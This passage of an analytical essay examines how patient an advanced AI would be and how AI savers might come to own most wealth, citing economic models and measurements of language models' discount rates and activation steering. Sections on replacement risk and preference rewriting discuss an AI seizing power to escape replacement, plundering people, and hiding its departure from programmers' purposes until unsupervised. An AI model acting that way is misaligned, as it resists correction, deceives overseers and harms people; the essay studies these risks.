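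Very patient savers who discounted at 0.1% would lower this hurdle only from 33% to 30.1%, because most of it comes from obsolescence. But machines become obsolete quickly only while technology improves quickly. If progress stopped and machines lost 5% a year to wear alone, the hurdle would be 8% for Albrecht's savers and 5.1% for the patient ones, so the patient savers could keep building machines long after everyone else had stopped.

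His objection is a good one against the claim that labour's share must fall to zero, but it is weaker as an argument about who will own the capital. In Becker's economy, the most patient household ends up owning everything even though accumulation stops there too. Wages protect workers in that economy. But Albrecht mentions land as one thing that could eventually stop capital from growing, and if land ran out before machines needed more workers, wages might offer little protection.

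### AIs that save on their own account

In Trammell and Patel's essay, AIs do the work and give investment advice, but people own the capital. Trammell and Patel expect the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated investors to inherit most of it. A reader replied that AIs would probably own the capital, because rapid change would create new kinds of capital and AIs would know better than people which kinds to buy.

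In June 2026, Patel, who hosts a podcast, discussed this possibility with Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Patel argued that AIs, or firms that use them, would differ in how much they wanted to grow, and that those which saved the most would come to own most of the economy, even if there were only a few of them.

A fortune owned by an AI might last much longer than one owned by a person. Rich people die, and their heirs or foundations often spend the money. Trammell thinks this is one reason people who always want more have never taken over the economy. An AI might never die, and Trammell and Patel note that an AI may be able to commit itself to a policy much more easily than a person can.

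AIs might also spend their money differently from people. Imas thinks people could stay employed in work that customers value because a person does it, such as comforting a patient. In one of his experiments, people were willing to pay much more for an art print made by an artist than for one made by an AI, though they would pay a good deal less for the artist's print if there were 500 copies. But he sees no reason to expect an independent AI to prefer dealing with people. If AIs owned most of the wealth, this kind of work would depend on what the people who owned the rest spent on it.

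Suppose people and AIs start with half the wealth each, and everyone earns a return of about 10.1% a year. People spend 1% of their wealth each year and AIs spend 0.1%, which is roughly what savers with discount rates of 1% and 0.1% would spend if η = 1. People's wealth then grows by 9% a year and the AIs' by 10%.

| Years | People's share of all wealth | People's wealth (start = 1) | AIs' wealth (start = 1) |
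| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 39% | 74 | 117 |
| 100 | 29% | 5,529 | 13,781 |
| 500 | 1% | 5 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^20 |

After a century, people have lost more than two fifths of their share, but they are some 5,500 times as rich as at the start. The same gap could arise even if everyone were equally patient, if people had worse investments. Trammell and Patel point out that private companies, which ordinary savers can rarely invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

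Growth would almost certainly reach a physical limit before year 500. Suppose it stops after a century, and the return falls to the AIs' discount rate of 0.1%. People who still spend 1% of their wealth each year then get poorer in absolute terms, by about 0.9% a year. They are so rich by then that their wealth takes more than 900 years to fall back to its starting level, but it keeps shrinking after that.

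### Whether a rich AI would ever have enough

Imas doubts that many owners would go on accumulating wealth for its own sake. People usually want a certain amount of comfort and then the admiration of others, and the great industrialists of the past built libraries with their money. If most owners came to want little more, the return on capital would fall, and they would spend more and invest less.

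Patel answered that the industrialists gave their money away because they were going to die. Trammell replied more generally that people who never have enough will save more than people who do, so they will eventually own most of the wealth, and their wants will determine what the economy produces. Imas accepted that his own argument did not rule out a few exceptions taking over.

Even if most owners of wealth were fairly easily satisfied, a few exceptions would soon matter. Suppose the satisfied owners hold 99% of all wealth and let it grow by 5% a year, while the others never have enough and grow their 1% by 10% a year. The second group owns half of all wealth after about 99 years.

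Owners can behave like this for reasons other than a love of money. Trammell mentions people who want political or religious influence and have to keep up with their rivals, and utilitarians who would use any amount of wealth to create more happy beings. Patel's example is a self-replicating space probe, which can use each new solar system to make more probes.

Noah Smith, who expects people to keep well-paid work, thinks a superintelligence might stop wanting things. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), which Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes at length, he argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself perfectly content and would then have no use for endless land or energy. He suggests deliberately giving fairly smart AIs this ability so that they become content and harmless. He also proposes developing space, where machines cope much better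 than people, to reduce competition for resources on Earth.

However, an AI might refuse to rewrite itself. If it wants paperclips, it will judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and it would make fewer if it became content. Trammell's reply to Imas also applies. Even if 99 AIs in 100 made themselves content, the remaining one could end up with most of the wealth. Smith's idea would therefore have to work on nearly every AI, or something else would have to stop the rest from growing.

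### When the share matters more than the amount

For most purposes, people who are 5,500 times as rich need not care that AIs are richer still, since their medicine works just as well. Workers' pay can even rise while their share of income falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that automation in a competitive economy raises wages while reducing labour's share of output if that share starts above a threshold that depends on capital per worker. But in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell points out that labour's share falls toward zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. If machines outnumber people and can do everything people do, the machines' owners will collect more income than workers, just as the world's non-Italians together earn more than Italians.

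People's share of wealth matters more for things whose supply is fixed. Trammell notes that one robot might build a hundred others in a year while the number of ballerinas stays the same. The supply of land is also fixed. Suppose everyone in the example spends the same fraction of their wealth on land. After a century, the price of land has risen about 9,700-fold but people's wealth only about 5,500-fold, so they can afford 43% less land than at the start. If they need 5% of the world's land to feed themselves, they can no longer afford it after about 320 years, unless they spend a larger fraction of their wealth on land than AIs do.

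People who already own enough land can avoid this by never selling it, but they may be tempted to sell. An AI that discounts at 0.1% a year values a field's future harvests 50 times as highly as an owner who discounts at 5%, so both would be glad to trade at a price between their two valuations. But if the owner spent the proceeds, the owner's grandchildren would inherit neither the field nor the money.

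Economists like taxing land because nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it, but a land tax could force such a sale. If the tax depends on what an AI would pay to put solar panels on a field, a farmer may have to sell the field to pay it. Sharing the government's revenue from the tax equally among people would help, because they would then gain as land became more valuable. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn at most about 5% of the world's income today. They expect this to rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, though perhaps not for a long time.

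The same could happen with energy. People can build more power stations while there is room for them, but if AIs eventually collected all the sunlight they could reach, people could use more energy only by outbidding the AIs.

Relative wealth also matters for political power, because winning a lobbying fight or a war depends on being stronger than the other side. Maresca's 2025 model shows how competition over relative wealth could affect savers even before AI replaces workers. He assumes that a household's share of the AI workforce will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives, so that one 10% richer than average gets 10% more AI labour. Households save heavily to get ahead of one another, and the one-year interest rate rises to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Because they all do this, nobody gets ahead and everyone has less to spend until the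 technology arrives. If households were competing with more patient AIs, the AIs could get ahead, because they would be willing to give up more present consumption.

In principle, a small tax could stop people's share from falling. In the example, if the AIs gave people slightly less than half a percent of their own wealth each year, both sides would keep half. Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital whose rate rises with wealth. They also suggest requiring the rich to spend a minimum amount each year, which would stop the most patient savers from outgrowing everyone else.

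But both policies need a government that can enforce them. TheZvi notes in *Dos Capital* that the argument assumes such a government, and also that everyone will respect property claims indefinitely, however large they become. Owners can avoid a national tax by investing abroad, and fast growth makes this easier. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one country raises its taxes, and the investor then reinvests all the returns from both countries in the other. The second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years if capital returns 5% a year, but in less than a year if it returns 100%. A tax haven could then outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

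Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep some political power even if nobody needed their work, because they could still do a lot of damage. The reader who expected AIs to own the capital found this unconvincing. Biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and a state that feared its citizens would have a reason to want fewer of them.

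People could also keep up by saving at the same rate as the AIs, perhaps by putting their wealth in trusts that patient AIs manage for them. In the example, they would immediately have to cut their annual spending from 1% of their wealth to 0.1%. Their wealth would then grow as fast as the AIs', but for about 250 years they would spend less each year than if they had kept spending 1%.

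## How patient an advanced AI would be

The arguments about patient AI all depend on the discount rate of a machine that does not yet exist. Thompson expects that rate to be low because a superintelligence with backups has no natural lifespan. He argues that nearly all of its existence would lie in the future, which would compel it to give later years far more weight than a person does.

### A long life and a low discount rate

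A long life gives an agent more years to care about, but it doesn't determine how much the agent cares about each one. Suppose an AI is certain to live forever, earns one unit a year and discounts future earnings at 5% a year. The first hundred years account for more than 99% of the value it places on all its future earnings, so learning that it would stop operating after a century would give it almost no reason to change its plans. Conversely, a person with a year to live may care enough about later decades to plant an orchard for her grandchildren.

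The risk of death also explains little of human impatience. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, cite estimates that our ancestors' yearly risk of dying ran from 1% at age ten to 4% at sixty. Studies of people today find discount rates as high as 12–20%. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite an average from experiments of about 33%. They stress, however, that estimates vary enormously and that models of whole economies usually assume about 5%. Someone who discounts at 33% and has a 1% yearly risk of death would still discount at about 32% if that risk vanished. Tannira and Bettencourt suspect that much of the remainder comes from people's circumstances, such as what they could earn by not waiting and how close they are to subsistence.

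Thompson could reply that an AI has no evolutionary past and need not share whatever else makes people impatient. That's true, but then we can't infer its time preference from its lifespan either. That preference would depend on how its designers trained it, and they might make it impatient on purpose.

### The risk of replacement

Backups protect an AI from disk failure, but its owner could still replace it with a newer model, or a rival could erase every copy. If the chance of this each year is h and the AI's yearly rate of time preference is ρ, a reward one year away keeps only (1 − h)/(1 + ρ) of its value. If h is 20%, even an AI with no time preference (ρ = 0) would want 1.25 units next year in exchange for one unit now, because it has only an 80% chance of being there to collect them.

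| The AI's own time preference | Discount rate without the hazard | Discount rate with a 20% hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 5% | 5% | 31% |

At this level of hazard, the AI's native patience has little effect on its behavior. In the first example of Thompson's model, leaving people productive returned 50% a year, and an AI facing a 20% hazard would still leave them productive. When people had more wealth to seize, the return was only about 3%, so a yearly hazard slightly above 3% would make even a perfectly patient AI plunder them.

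Growiec and Prettner show that a retirement date the AI knows in advance adds nothing to its discount rate for the years before that date, because the AI is certain to keep running until then. If a perfectly patient AI with Thompson's payoffs knew it had exactly ten years left, it would tax people for nine years and plunder them in the tenth.

The AI may also be able to reduce the hazard, for example by seizing power from the people who could retire it. Suppose it earns 3 units a year. If it has no time preference, its future is worth 15 units with a 20% hazard and 300 with a 1% hazard. If it has a time preference of 50%, the same change raises the value only from 6.4 to 8.8. A patient AI therefore has a much stronger reason to escape replacement. Thompson's argument best fits an AI that has already escaped replacement and has no rivals left. Before then, the same AI might treat people as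 if it were very impatient.

### Goals that outlive the agent

Retirement matters less to an AI if its successors have the same goals. Thompson's AI, for example, wants paperclips to be made, whether by itself or by another machine.

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much this changes the discount rate. In their model, people are impatient only because of two risks, a yearly chance m that an individual dies and a yearly chance M that humanity goes extinct. A selfish person doesn't care which of the two kills them, so their discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m). Someone who values their descendants' consumption as much as their own, in a family of constant size, has a discount factor of 1 − M. New members replace those who die, so only the risk of extinction matters.

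From a gene's point of view, births only partly make up for deaths, because a child inherits only about half of each parent's genome. The discount factor then becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much each birth preserves. The same formula can describe an AI if α is, roughly, the share of its goals that a successor keeps. If the AI has a 20% chance of being replaced each year (m) and a 0.1% chance of being destroyed along with all possible successors (M), its discount factor is 0.999 × 0.8^(1−α).

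| Share of its goals that successors keep | Discount rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25% |
| Half | 12% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| All | 0.1% |

An AI would be as patient as Thompson expects only if its successors kept nearly all of its goals. Even if each successor kept 90% of its predecessor's goals, the losses would add up, and the AI would discount the future at more than 20 times the rate Stern used for climate change. A routine upgrade might preserve an AI's goals well enough. But if a company replaced an AI because it disliked the AI's goals, it would make sure the successor had different ones.

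Making more copies of itself doesn't protect an AI against a danger that would destroy them all. Growiec and Prettner find that, paradoxically, a greater risk of extinction makes people less willing to invest in preventing it, because it makes them more impatient. A safeguard that pays off in ten years keeps 90% of its value if the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, but only 11% if the risk is 20%. They allow for an exception when people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. An AI that could end the threat by seizing power would be in the same position. In either case, an agent's patience depends on the risk it believes it faces, so an AI could be impatient just because it overestimated the threat from its rivals.

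### Thinking faster

An AI could also fit far more thought into a year than a person does. The LessWrong essay *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* imagines a mind that works a million times as fast as a human brain and experiences a year every thirty seconds. To such a mind, light would seem to travel at about the speed of a jetliner. The essay argues that each increase in speed would raise the opportunity cost of slow projects, so fast minds would improve their own computers instead of settling other stars.

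If an AI discounted by the time it experienced, thinking faster would make it extremely impatient. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast as people would care as little about next year as a person with the same discount rate cares about 1,000 years from now. At a discount rate of 1% per experienced year, it would value a benefit next year at 0.005% of the same benefit today. At 0.1%, it would value it at 37%, which amounts to a discount rate of about 170% per calendar year. That is well above the 50% at which Thompson's AI switches from taxing to plundering, and people's harvests would still take a calendar year to grow.

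Several readers of the essay rejected this way of discounting. One argued that a machine's discount rate should depend on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can predict, whatever its speed. The author thought this was probably right for most agents but found it difficult to show why it should always hold. Another reader suggested that living a million times longer would offset thinking a million times faster, which repeats Thompson's inference from a long life to a low discount rate. Others thought the essay treated AIs too much like bored humans. An AI could wait, or switch itself off until something happened, and it would care whether its goal was achieved in the end.

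The readers seem to be right about any AI whose goal concerns the outside world. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to measure a delay by how many thoughts it has while waiting, and if its time preference is zero, it stays zero however fast the AI thinks. If an owner replaces models every few calendar years, thinking faster doesn't bring an AI's retirement closer either. Discounting by experienced time would also undermine the essay's conclusion, because a mind too impatient to wait to reach the stars would also be too impatient to wait for new chips. In the essay's own example, if a new generation of chips took only eight hours to produce, a mind running a billion times as fast as a brain would experience the wait as about a million years.

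Training could still link patience to speed, because reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards per step rather than per hour. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a system that acts once a minute gives a reward an hour away 55% of its full weight, while one that acts once a second gives it practically none. If a system kept this discounting after training, running it faster would make it less patient, but its goals may not follow the discounting used to train it.

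Some readers also pointed out that a single AI willing to wait for distant resources could end up with nearly all of them, even if most fast minds preferred not to wait.

### Selection among copies

Among savers, selection favours the patient. Among agents that multiply by copying themselves, it can favour haste.

Economists and anthropologists have studied how evolution shapes human patience. Robson and Samuelson credit Hansson and Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990) and Rogers's *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* with the idea that evolution should lead people to discount the future at the growth rate of the population they compete with. Adding the chance of dying gives a discount rate equal to population growth plus mortality, because a parent who puts off having a child may die first, and other people's descendants multiply in the meantime. If the population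 grows by 2% and 3% of people die each year, a parent needs about 5% more children next year to make up for the delay.

AIs could copy themselves much faster than people have children. If their number doubled every month and none died, one copy made now would become two next month and about 4,000 in a year. An AI that passed up that copy to get 3,000 copies in a year would have fewer descendants than one that copied itself immediately.

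In this model, immortality doesn't make the selected agents more patient. Suppose each agent makes one copy of itself a year. If half of all agents, old and new, die each year, the population stays the same size, and the deaths make a copy now worth two next year. If no agent ever dies, the population doubles every year, and that growth also makes a copy now worth two next year. Robson and Samuelson prove that, in general, changing the death rate leaves the sum of the death rate and the growth rate unchanged.

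Growth can't continue forever, and how it ends affects how patient the surviving AIs are. If AIs keep copying themselves quickly and most copies soon die for lack of electricity, selection will keep favouring impatience. If they rarely copy themselves and rarely die, it will favour patience. If each agent made one copy every thousand years, selection would favour a discount rate of about 0.1% a year. Thompson's patient, backed-up AI would do well in such a world.

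AIs that run the same software may also share the same weaknesses. Robson and Samuelson show that shared risks do more damage than separate ones. Suppose agents still make one copy a year, but 90% survive in good years and 10% in bad ones, for an average of 50%. After one good year and one bad year, the population is 36% of its original size, whereas a steady 50% survival rate would leave it unchanged. A copy now is still worth two next year, so the true discount rate is 100% a year, but anyone who estimated it by combining the average growth and death rates would get only about 20%. Robson and Samuelson suggest that epidemics, bad harvests and other shared risks may explain why people are so much more impatient than you would expect from their own risk of death.

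Hansson and Stuart find that selected agents act as if they gave equal weight to the welfare per head of every generation, with no discounting. But when each generation is larger than the last, savings have to be shared among more people, so saving is worthwhile only if the savings grow at least as fast as the population. This looks like discounting at the rate of population growth, which makes the result consistent with the points above. Once the population stopped growing, these agents would save for any positive return.

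Copying software also differs from having children, because a copy inherits everything. Rogers predicted that evolution would lead to a real interest rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, found that Rogers's basic insight holds but that the 2% figure doesn't follow from it. The economist Robin Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, attributed the 2 in ln 2 to sexual reproduction. He expected this factor to disappear as minds found other ways to pass on information, and he predicted very patient descendants who reproduce without sex.

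Hanson relied on an analysis of investors, whose wealth grows while they wait, which helps to explain why he expected patience where the model of copying predicts haste. Suppose that AIs double every month, and one of them builds a factory instead of copying itself. It doesn't fall behind if the factory lets it make three copies next month for every one it gave up. So the haste that selection favours is a demand for a high return, which an agent can get by investing as well as by copying. Leaving people on land that AIs could use would have to yield as much as the fastest way of making more AIs, just as it would have to compete with other investments during a boom.

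Once growth ended, an AI that had copied itself quickly only to keep up with its rivals could become patient again. But if selection had fixed a high discount rate in an AI, it would keep that rate and might still prefer quickly seizing what people have to earning a lasting income from them.

### Keeping or changing a discount rate

An AI that can rewrite its own goals could change its discount rate, but it would often have no reason to. An agent that discounts by the same percentage every year agrees with its future self about every choice. Changing the rate would only lead its future self to make choices that its present self thinks are worse. This holds whether the rate is 0.1% or 100% a year, so an AI that started out very impatient wouldn't reason its way to patience.

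Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if an agent discounts outcomes by how far away they are, only a constant discount rate keeps it to its plans. With any other kind of discounting, it will generally later abandon the plan that seems best today, even if everything happens as it expected. Strotz distinguishes this from giving extra weight to a particular date. Someone can care more about having champagne on their birthday than on other days, for example, without ever changing their mind about it.

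*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) illustrates the problem with a hyperbolic discounter, which multiplies a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). The agent can have 16 units of reward on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday.

| When it decides | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 8 | 10 | Wait |
| Tuesday | 16 | 15 | Take the 16 |

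The agent intends on Monday to wait, but changes its mind on Tuesday. An agent that multiplied value by 0.6 for each day of delay would prefer to wait on both days. For people who live under an AI that discounts hyperbolically, its promises are a poor guide to what it will do, even if it is sincere when it makes them.

An AI that foresaw its own change of mind might be more dangerous still. Under Thompson's payoffs, plundering people yields 10 units now and 1 unit in every year after that, while taxing them yields 4 units a year. If the AI discounts hyperbolically by the year and expects to plunder people next year if it doesn't do so now, plundering now is worth 10.5 units over the two years, and taxing now and plundering next year is worth only 9. It therefore plunders now, even though it would have preferred a long period of taxation and would hold back today if it could trust itself to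 go on taxing for another ten years.

Strotz describes two ways to deal with such a conflict. An agent can precommit, by removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it, or it can settle for the best plan that its later self will follow. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an AI may also be able to rewrite its preferences, which people cannot do. It would replace 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the change. On Tuesday, m is 1, so the 16 units are worth 8 and the 30 units are worth 10, as they were on Monday, and the AI waits.

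The repair also makes the AI more patient over time. If it discounts by the year, its discount rate for the coming year is 100% when it makes the repair, 9% ten years later, 1% after a century and 0.1% after a millennium. People might eventually do well under such an AI if they survived the first few years.

An AI that was impatient because it did not know its hazard rate could become more patient without any repair. Tannira and Bettencourt show that averaging over a suitable range of possible hazard rates produces the same hyperbolic formula. Each year the AI survives is evidence that its hazard rate is low, so its discount rate falls on the same schedule as the repaired one. It keeps to its plans because it expected from the start to become more patient if it survived.

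Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AI's preferences emerged unpredictably from its code, they would almost certainly be inconsistent over time, since most ways of discounting are. This argument is weak because training may favour some ways of discounting over others. Their better argument is that an AI could pick up the inconsistency from human preferences, and researchers have begun to test whether current language models have done so. Financial markets would only partly correct the inconsistency. An AI that can borrow and lend at 5% should compare sums of money at 5% whatever its preferences. But, as Strotz cautions, this does not mean that it discounts its own satisfaction at a constant rate, so it could still abandon its plans for spending the money.

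Even an inconsistent AI might not rewrite itself. Its creators may have prevented it from changing its goals, or it may dislike changing them for its own sake. It might instead try to bind its later self, for example by making that self less intelligent and so more willing to defer to the original plan, though Miller and Yampolskiy admit that this would be dangerous for the AI. They also note that a clock based on elapsed time becomes unreliable if the AI travels close to the speed of light, so a copy returning from another solar system could disagree with the one that stayed at home.

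One of their reasons why an AI might put off the change is very weak. They suggest that even a the few nanoseconds of delay involved would put some of the universe's resources out of reach forever. By Ord's figures, an AI with no time preference would lose about one part in 10^26 of the resources it could reach for each nanosecond of delay, and it could easily lose more through a single bad decision by an inconsistent later self.

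The most worrying reason an AI might delay rewriting its preferences applies while it is still under human control. The rewrite would reveal that it could depart from the purposes its programmers gave it, so it might wait until nobody could stop it. People who had seen it make hasty choices under supervision could then be wrong to expect the same haste afterwards.

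## What has been measured in language models

Researchers have tested current language models with the questions that economists use to measure patience in people, though nobody can yet test a superintelligence. They offer a model some money now or more money later, and vary the later sum until the model switches. If a model prefers $100 today to $104 in a year but would wait for $106, its choices imply an annual discount rate between 4% and 6%.

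### Implied interest rates

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested 16 models this way. Each model had to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ran from $101 to $120 in steps of a dollar. The researchers asked every question 20 times, swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions, and then looked for the yearly interest rate that best matched all of a model's choices. A reliability score measures how closely the choices follow that rate, with 1 as a perfect match. These are eight of the 16:

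| Model | Implied yearly rate | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet would make the user wait a year only for a payment of about $112 or more, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet would do so for about $107. The newer Claude model also switches more cleanly between the options. Newer models aren't always more patient, though. Gemini 3 Pro Preview has twice the discount rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was especially impatient over one month, and Fish and colleagues suggest it may have been allowing for the trouble of arranging a later payment.

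Telling the model the user's name made almost no difference to the rates. Across 36 names and six models, the choice of model explained about 98% of the variation. All 16 models were released between May 2024 and November 2025, however, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

### Constant or hyperbolic discounting

An earlier study, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), examined the shape of the discount curve by offering models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later sum that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. Hyperbolic discounting can lead an agent to abandon its own plans or rewrite itself. As models got larger, the hyperbolic curve fitted better and the constant rate fitted worse.

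Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future. The shape of the discount curve alone doesn't show this, because how steeply an agent discounts also matters. If a hyperbolic agent and an agent with a constant rate both value a reward one year away at half its size, the hyperbolic agent values a reward five years away at 17% and the other values it at 3%. But an agent with a constant rate of 5% a year would value it at 78%.

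Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so their result describes only the remaining ones. The trend may also not have continued. In tests by Fish and colleagues, a single discount rate matched GPT-5's choices almost perfectly over delays from a month to five years, so the choices showed little sign of hyperbolic discounting. Newer models tended to have higher reliability scores.

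### Models with no consistent rate

Smaller models often have no meaningful discount rate. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave several open models choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week, with delays of up to 180 days. They calculated how much extra money it took for each model to choose the later payment. For Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with about four billion parameters, longer delays took less compensation, the opposite of what discounting would produce. Most of the other models showed no sensible pattern either. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, for which longer delays took more compensation, though the amounts changed when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

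These questions are more useful for detecting incoherent models than for measuring patient ones. In one set, the smallest reward for waiting was an extra 17% for a delay of at most six weeks, so a model with any of the rates in the table above would always have waited. If a model nearly always waits, a few stray answers can shift the fitted pattern in either direction.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models account for a deadline when choosing between rewards. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but a small version of Qwen3 still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its answer depended mainly on which option was listed first. Of 30 models, only leading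 commercial ones, including the Claude models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models relied on a simple shortcut that failed at longer horizons.

Different questionnaires also give very different discount rates. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a standard set of 27 questions and found that models discount three to eight times less steeply than people. Extending their fitted curves to a full year gives the models rates of about 60% to 160%, while Fish and colleagues found none above 12%. Some of the gap may come from testing different models, but a model's rate on one questionnaire is a poor guide to its rate on another.

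### Asking a model to be patient

A model with a stable time preference might still act on a different one when told to. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Each model then saw eight choices between money sooner and 20 cents in four weeks, and gave the number of the first question at which it would wait. The most patient answer corresponds to a discount factor of 0.95 and the least patient to 0.62, so the instruction could change a model's measured discount factor by at most 0.33.

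Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models that work through a problem before they answer, came close to this. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 gave the same answer whatever the instruction, and Llama 3 8B's answers were scattered almost at random.

The two models that followed the instruction also responded to other roles. They became patient when told to act as a finance minister and impatient when told to imagine living through a disaster. They also chose patiently when told to act as an AI. Mazyaki and colleagues think these models regard themselves as future-oriented, but the models may have been playing the part of an AI as people usually imagine one, much as they played the finance minister.

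The test's scale is too coarse to show how patient any of the models were. A discount factor of 0.95 over four weeks is equivalent to a discount rate of about 95% a year, so a model that discounted at 0.1% a year and one that discounted at 50% a year would both give the most patient answer.

### Finding time preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the part of the small Qwen3 model that determines its choice between short-term and long-term options. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether an answer was short-term or long-term. Using the activations at layer 26, it was right 99% of the time.

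That shows the information is in the model, but not that the model uses it. To test this, the researchers ran the model on two prompts with different time horizons, copied the activations of one component from the first run into the second, and checked how much the model's choice changed. The component with the largest effect was in the part of layer 24 that moves information between words. Several methods of this kind pointed to layers 17 to 35. In those layers, time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters, which were reduced to a preference for either the short term or the long term just before the model began its reply.

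The researchers then tried to change the preference. They used the classifier to find the direction in which activations for long-term answers differ from those for short-term answers, and pushed the model's activations in that direction as it ran. At layer 22, this raised the odds that the model would favour the long-term answer from about 1.2 to 1 to about 4 to 1, so it would still favour the short-term answer about one time in five. A slightly stronger push made its writing worse. Pushing in the opposite direction made its preference more short-term, and its open-ended answers shifted from strategy to dealing with emergencies.

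The preference was easiest to read at layer 26, but steering there worked only weakly. The same layers also carry information about how reliable a chain of reasoning is, so they do more than weigh time. This is also the model that ignored deadlines. Whatever was found inside it influences its choices but doesn't amount to a coherent plan for the future.

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026), a follow-up on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, found a bigger effect. Mráz and Shenk calculated the steering direction from questions such as whether a project should focus on the next 30 days or the next ten years. They then asked the model whether a user should take a sum now or up to 100 times as much after a delay of between an hour and ten years.

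| Push on the activations | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the sum now (average) | Answers that chose to wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toward the short term | 8.3 | 36% |
| None | 2.7 | 55% |
| Toward the long term | 1.1 | 80% |

Given a choice between money now and a larger sum in ten years, the model steered toward the short term advised taking the money now even when the later sum was 100 times as large. When steered toward the long term, it advised waiting even for less than 1.8 times as much. These answers imply yearly discount rates of at least 58% and below 6%, respectively. The AI in Thompson's first example switches from taxing people to plundering them at a rate between these two, 50%.

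The strongest push was very large, more than a third of the normal size of the activations. But a random push of the same size had a smaller and less consistent effect, so the direction of the push matters. Mráz and Shenk caution that this direction may represent more than time preference, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent. A moderate push toward the long term also made the model's travel plans more sensible, so the direction may affect planning in general.

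### Whose patience the questions measure

If Thompson's AI discounted the future at the rate Fish and colleagues found for any of the 16 models, it would tax people in his first example. It would plunder them in the version where people have more to seize, because there it taxes only if its rate is about 3% or lower. But these rates may be very weak evidence of the models' own preferences.

The models were choosing for a user, who could invest $100 received now. If the user could earn 7% elsewhere, a good adviser would choose $100 now over $105 next year, even if neither of them had any time preference. The rates in the table are roughly what a person might hope to earn on savings or shares, so they could simply be the models' estimates of the user's rate of return. The models can also apply a different rate on request. When Fish and colleagues told 15 models which interest rate the user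 wanted, the models made the right choice at least 94% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models what they themselves preferred, but the answers are hard to interpret. A person who chooses $1,000 now can spend it, whereas it isn't clear what a language model would do with $1,000 at any time. Its answer may reflect what people have written about money, or the character it has learned to play. If a model did want money for itself and expected its developer to retire it within a few years, it would have a strong reason to take the $1,000 now. Its impatience would then come from a hazard, as in the calculations by Growiec and Prettner, and wouldn't be evidence of its time preference.

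*Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) reports that people make much the same choices whether or not the experimenter pays them. It also notes that people who doubt they will get the later payment tend to choose the sooner one, which can be mistaken for impatience. The finding about hypothetical payments doesn't carry over to models, because people know from spending real money what it is worth to them.

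Answers also vary with how researchers present the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments with different risks. The models ranked the investments fairly consistently, but moving an option to another place in the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, as could adding a third investment that was worse in every way. These effects changed choices only when a model was almost indifferent between two options. This is a problem for measuring time preference, because researchers calculate a discount rate from the points where a model is indifferent.

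### From a stated choice to a plan

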